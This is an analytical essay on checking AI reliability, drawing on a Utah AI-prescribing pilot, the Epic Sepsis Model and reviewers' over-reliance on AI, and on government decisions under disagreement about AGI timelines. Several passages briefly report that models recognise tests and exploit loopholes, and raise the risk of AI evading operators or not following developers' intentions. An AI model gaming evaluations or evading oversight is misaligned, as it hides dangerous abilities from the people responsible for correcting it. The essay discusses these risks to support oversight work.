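Sampling is a much weaker check. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 0.5% contain a serious error, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five errors. That may be acceptable for creams, but it would be a poor way to supervise drugs with dangerous side effects.

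Utah also limits what Nolla can do with a good record. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows only the services in Nolla's proposal. It also forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, so Nolla must include patients' losses in its own calculation. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says he hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Results from 500 adults with acne would provide very little evidence about influenza, so the patient count should start again for influenza.

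An earlier Utah pilot handled this problem well. In it, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no errors, that would support an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for each class, whereas a pooled total could hide a higher error rate in one class.

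In April, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot even though it was well staged, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter making the recommendation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. The sample was small, though, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

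### What a clean record doesn't cover

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. If only 20 of Utah's first 500 patients had dark skin, a clean record would support a bound of 0.6% for a similar mix of patients, but about 14% for patients with dark skin. If Nolla later advertised in a city with a different population, the 0.6% would no longer apply.

The rule also works only if errors are independent. A fault in how the system reads one questionnaire answer could result in everyone with a particular allergy getting the same wrong cream. Testers would see either no errors or a cluster of them, depending on whether anyone with that allergy had enrolled. Human doctors make mistakes too, but large numbers of them seldom start making the same mistake at the same time.

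A track record applies only to the model and harness that produced it. When a developer updates either, the organisation can't simply add the new version's results to the old total. But it can run the new version on old cases whose correct answers it already knows, which takes little effort. This works only if the developer hasn't used those cases to improve the system.

### A narrow tool that failed in other hospitals

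Tools built for a single job can fail too, so avoiding general systems does not guarantee safety. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a failure in hospitals, was built only to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, a medical software company, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It was a form of logistic regression, a statistical method far simpler than a language model.

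Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers found 63%, compared with Epic's figures of 76–83%. The tool issued alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Correct alerts therefore covered a little over 2% of all patients, but 7% had sepsis, so the tool missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

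Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined success. It identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The tool could score well, then, by recognising patients doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Other outside tests of the tool gave results from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

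Epic then rebuilt the tool. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with areas under the curve from 82% to 92%, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 83–86%. But all four health systems had first adjusted the tool using data from their own past patients, so the results don't show how it performs without that step.

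Even after the adjustment, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, had to set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. The tool also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, and the study excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a blood count. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases, although some of those patients may have been obviously ill on arrival.

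Using the tool can also distort later measurements of its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

The tool's narrow purpose made it easier to check, because researchers could compare one score with one outcome. A hospital testing a general-purpose assistant would have to choose which of its many uses to examine. But the narrow purpose didn't protect anyone until somebody checked the tool, and as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

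### Reviewers who trust too much, or too little

Review works only if the reviewer notices errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

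| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the insurer's reviewers caught only 19.8% of errors, a claim would cost about $21, the same as with no review. If they caught 45.5%, it would cost about $16. These figures are only illustrations, since rating a mammogram is much harder than checking most claims. The experiment also used a simulated system that was wrong far more often than most products. Radiologists might grow more suspicious of such a system, or pay even less attention to one that rarely errs.

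*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, which is when an organisation most needs them not to. Explanations of the system's reasoning don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

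People don't inevitably over-rely on AI systems. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial published in January 2026, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's output. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes, and it would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot completely.

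Ignoring a good system can also lead to worse decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Access to the model hardly helped the physicians, perhaps because they rejected its correct answers or asked it poor questions. In a clinic, someone also has to examine the patient and decide what to ask, so the model's advantage on written cases may not carry over. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites newer work suggesting that physicians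 benefit more when they are trained to use AI.

Over-reliance affects the Utah pilot's main measure too. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and physicians noticed half of those errors, they would agree with it 95% of the time and the AI would meet the target. The figure would be more trustworthy if some physicians wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

An organisation can measure its reviewers in a similar way by secretly adding known errors to their work and correcting any they miss before those do harm. If the insurer's staff caught 75 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 66% and 82%, and the reviewed model would cost between about $8.60 and $11.80 per claim. The insurer would have to repeat the test periodically, because reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct claims in a row may stop looking closely.

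## How should governments prepare while experts disagree?

A government deciding whether to prepare for much more capable AI can't test it the way an insurer can test a current model on a few hundred of its own claims, because the more capable systems don't exist yet. The government has to rely partly on forecasts, and experts' forecasts of when those systems will arrive differ by decades.

### What the forecasters were forecasting

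AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey with its 2025 panel report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them from universities and just over half from North America.

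The question was about a method and set no date, so a researcher who expected AGI by 2030 could still have answered "very unlikely" if she thought it would take a new idea. The panel's reasons included the weakness of AI systems at long-term planning and continuous learning. Planning has improved a great deal since then, but nobody has published good evidence that models can learn on the job.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the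 useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, and the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

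In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They use the term for AI so good that a company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

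The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that Benaich gives no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction. Benaich usually scores his own predictions, and he does so strictly. He counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

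Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers wouldn't count if it fell short in one small profession. If a government waited to act until a system met this definition, AI could seriously affect jobs or security long before then.

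Wording can also change the answers of otherwise similar people. The group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 (Thomas, Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 2025). Their combined answers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

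But some of the disagreement is real. Lifland and colleagues' performance standard, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as high as LEAP's, yet they expect AI to meet it decades earlier. They brought their forecast forward mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that this is evidence only about automating AI research. It can't show whether the gains will carry over to fields where data is slow to collect, which people with later forecasts doubt.

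Most forecasters have recently been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge solved one in 2026, proving the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. This record is a good reason to bring short-term forecasts forward, but a weaker reason to change forecasts for 2050, which may depend on obstacles nobody has reached yet.

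Individual forecasters also change their dates quickly, and in both directions. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for "strong AGI" from 2028 to 2030. In early 2026, he moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Even if experts agreed completely, a lot of uncertainty would remain, because Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half came from each person's own uncertainty.

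### When the disagreement doesn't matter

A fruit grower who hears a frost warning has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Covering the trees costs money whether or not the frost comes, but losing the crop costs more. Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for such decisions. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing would avoid, and p the probability of the danger. Preparing costs C in every case, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

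p > C / L

Suppose one expert puts the probability of a dangerous development at 10% and another at 80%. The table shows what each expert should recommend for two measures that each cost 1 unit, say a billion dollars.

| Avoided loss | Threshold | Expert at 10% | Expert at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Prepare, since it saves 2 on average | Prepare, since it saves 16 |
| 4 | 25% | Don't prepare, since it saves only 0.4 | Prepare, since it saves 3.2 |

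A minister can act without finding out which expert is right if the avoided loss is 20, but should find better evidence or look for a cheaper measure if it is 4.

L is only the damage that the measure would prevent. If an attack on hospital computers would do 100 units of damage and better backups would prevent a fifth of it, L is 20. The probability used must be that of the attack, which hackers with capable AI could carry out years before any system meets LEAP's definition of AGI. Surveys about AGI are therefore only indirect evidence for this decision.

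The rule assumes that someone can estimate C and L and that only average losses matter. A government might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe its country couldn't recover from, just as a household buys fire insurance that costs more than its expected claims.

### Deciding without a probability

Some people think no single probability can express what we know about an unprecedented event. They can instead use minimax regret, which means picking the choice whose largest regret is smallest. A choice's regret in a given scenario is how much more it costs than the best choice for that scenario. The table applies this rule to the measure that divided the two experts, with a cost of 1 and an avoided loss of 4.

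| Choice | Regret if the danger arises | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 |

Minimax regret favours preparing, as did the expert who put the probability at 80%. With only these two choices and two scenarios, it does so whenever the avoided loss is more than twice the cost, which is the same as applying the cost-loss rule with a probability of 50%. So although minimax regret doesn't require anyone to state a probability, it is no more neutral than assuming 50%, and the expert who put the probability at 10% has good reason to reject it.

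The result also depends on which scenarios the table includes. Adding a far-fetched scenario with a loss of 1,000 can justify almost any precaution, because the rule ignores how unlikely the scenario is. A government can limit this by using a list that others have drawn up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

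### The evidence dilemma

A government can often wait and learn more before deciding, but both rules treat the decision as now or never. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

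Both errors are easy to find. Europe chose its compute threshold for systemic risk in 2023, and it was soon out of date. The safety report covers only research published before December 2025, so governments that rely on it alone will miss the advances of 2026.

We can extend the cost-loss rule to include waiting. Suppose that, whenever the danger is real, a warning arrives in time with probability w, and that there are no false alarms. Preparing now saves p × L − C on average. Waiting saves p × w × (L − C), because the government pays only if the warning comes. For the measure that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the results are:

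| Expert's probability | Saving from preparing now | Saving from waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.9 × w | w is above 53% |
| 80% | 15 | 15.2 × w | w is above 99% |

The two experts agreed that this measure was worth its cost, but they can still disagree about when to pay for it. If there is a 70% chance of a usable warning, the expert whose estimate is 10% should wait, while the expert whose estimate is 80% should act immediately. Good monitoring is therefore especially valuable to sceptics, because it lets a government delay spending that may never be necessary.

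### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign appears. The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks work this way. A government could similarly promise that if independent tests show a model can break into typical hospital software, hospitals will be able to use the model to find their own security weaknesses a month before the public gets access.

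People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can support the same commitment to act if a specified warning sign appears. A sceptic expects the commitment to require little, because she doesn't expect the sign to appear. Someone who expects rapid progress gets a response that officials have planned and funded in advance. They still have to agree on what counts as the sign, which is easier for a test of an AI system's hacking ability than for AGI.

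The commitment helps only if a warning comes in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A warning can also come too late if, for example, a developer has already published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

Companies also have to keep their safety promises. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counts 12 companies with published safety frameworks but finds that implementation is mixed. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company is most tempted to weaken its commitment when keeping it would delay a valuable product. A law reduces that temptation, as long as the regulator can check the test results.

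### Building resilience and reforming institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better at coping with AI, whatever form it takes. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but remained tools. They argue people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a research programme in November 2026, when they founded a non-profit called STABL. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In that case, making each model safe can't be the only defence, because somebody will always be able to get one without safeguards. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resilience measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure,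 developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to new threats. Many of these measures are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. For example, a hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions. They are equally critical of people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. If clinical trials are delaying new medicines, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators would judge the results.

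This programme would be too slow if AI advances very quickly. Reforming drug regulation or replacing a hospital's old computers takes years, so a government that started today would have achieved little by the end of 2027. Resilience also helps only if society survives the first shock in good enough condition to recover.

### Slowing down before 2027 is over

Lifland and colleagues think governments have much less time. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow its developers' intentions, and they expect that using such a system to design its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model. They therefore want developers to pause or greatly slow work on the most advanced models, ideally across the whole industry, and governments to then reach an international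 agreement.

Slowing or stopping frontier AI development is no longer a fringe position among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured it. That doesn't mean they expect superintelligence in 2027, since someone might want to slow down because of job losses or hacking.

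A pause in AI development could do a lot of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference of 1.15 million deaths that year is not an estimate of the harm a pause would do, because a pause might last only a year, and doctors and chemists could keep using existing models. But it is a reason not to assume that slowing down is a harmless precaution.

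The two camps disagree about more than dates. Suppose a danger would cause a loss of 20. Cheap measures, such as audits and backups, cost 1, while a pause costs 8 and prevents the whole loss. The table shows the average total cost of each choice, and which is cheapest depends heavily on how well the cheap measures work.

| Expert's probability | Do nothing | Cheap measures that cut the loss to 8 | Cheap measures that cut the loss only to 18 | Pause |
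|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 80% | 16 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 8 |

If cheap measures work well, both experts should choose them. If they hardly work, the expert whose estimate is 10% should do nothing and the expert whose estimate is 80% should want a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary controls to remain useful even if alignment fails, but Lifland and his co-authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government could therefore learn more from testing the controls on the best current models than from another survey about when AGI will arrive. Success on today's models wouldn't guarantee success on stronger ones, however.

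### What both camps support

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised when they failed to find any. Their joint statement that November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, has eleven points. Several are recommendations that a government could adopt without deciding whose forecast is right:

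- Keep current AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models both during and after training.
- Strengthen protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who study AI safety.
- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what AI can do and where people are using it.
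- Watch for rapid, secret improvements in AI inside a company.

Both camps also consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it. In the meantime, they advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

Most of these measures are less burdensome than a pause, so even a fairly low probability of serious harm would justify them. Audits and government expertise also make a timely warning more likely, which helps anyone who would rather wait. The camps can support the same audit for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan want evidence about how AI is spreading and what limits its effects, while the forecasters at the AI Futures Project want to know whether a company is close to automating its own research.

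They also agreed on some forecasts. They thought AI might master benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and the best models did so in 2026. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A system can do well on average and still occasionally make a mistake no travel agent would, such as booking a flight to London instead of Paris.

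The agreement also depended on how soon strong AGI was expected. Everyone who signed the statement expected it no earlier than 2029, though the AI Futures Project's forecasters said they agreed "only barely". A year later, those forecasters gave 2027 a much higher probability. They can still support audits and whistleblower protection, but they no longer think there is time to start with those and consider stronger measures later.

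### Present harms and slow laws

Preparing for uncertain dangers can take attention away from harms that people already suffer, which is one of Hanna and Bender's complaints about talk of AGI. The cost-loss rule can account for part of this objection if C includes the value of the work that officials would otherwise have done. The European unit that evaluates AI models is small, so every person it assigns to a hypothetical danger leaves fewer to investigate current complaints. If a measure costs 1 in money and displaces work worth 2, C is 3. With an avoided loss of 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%, and the expert who puts the probability at 10% should no longer support the measure.

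The objection is much weaker for measures that address both present and future harms. Incident reports can reveal a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice today as well as an agent that evades its operators next year. A team that works only on superintelligence scenarios does little for a patient who has just received bad advice, so the case for such a team depends much more on the forecasts.

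People who expect rapid progress worry instead that policies based on transparency may be too slow. A published safety report protects people only if someone with the power to act reads it. New York enacted its law on frontier models in late 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will be about a hundred times as long in two years. A legislature that collects reports for two years before drafting stronger rules could be writing them for models that are long out of date.

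A legislature could help the government respond faster by giving a regulator standby powers now. For example, a law could let the regulator order specific safeguards as soon as an audit finds an ability listed in the law, with the order lapsing after six months unless the legislature renews it. The time limit would give sceptics some protection against permanent rules based on a false alarm. People who expect rapid progress would get a response within days, provided that auditors have access to the models companies use internally. They would need that access because an AI that automates research could have its greatest effect before any public release.
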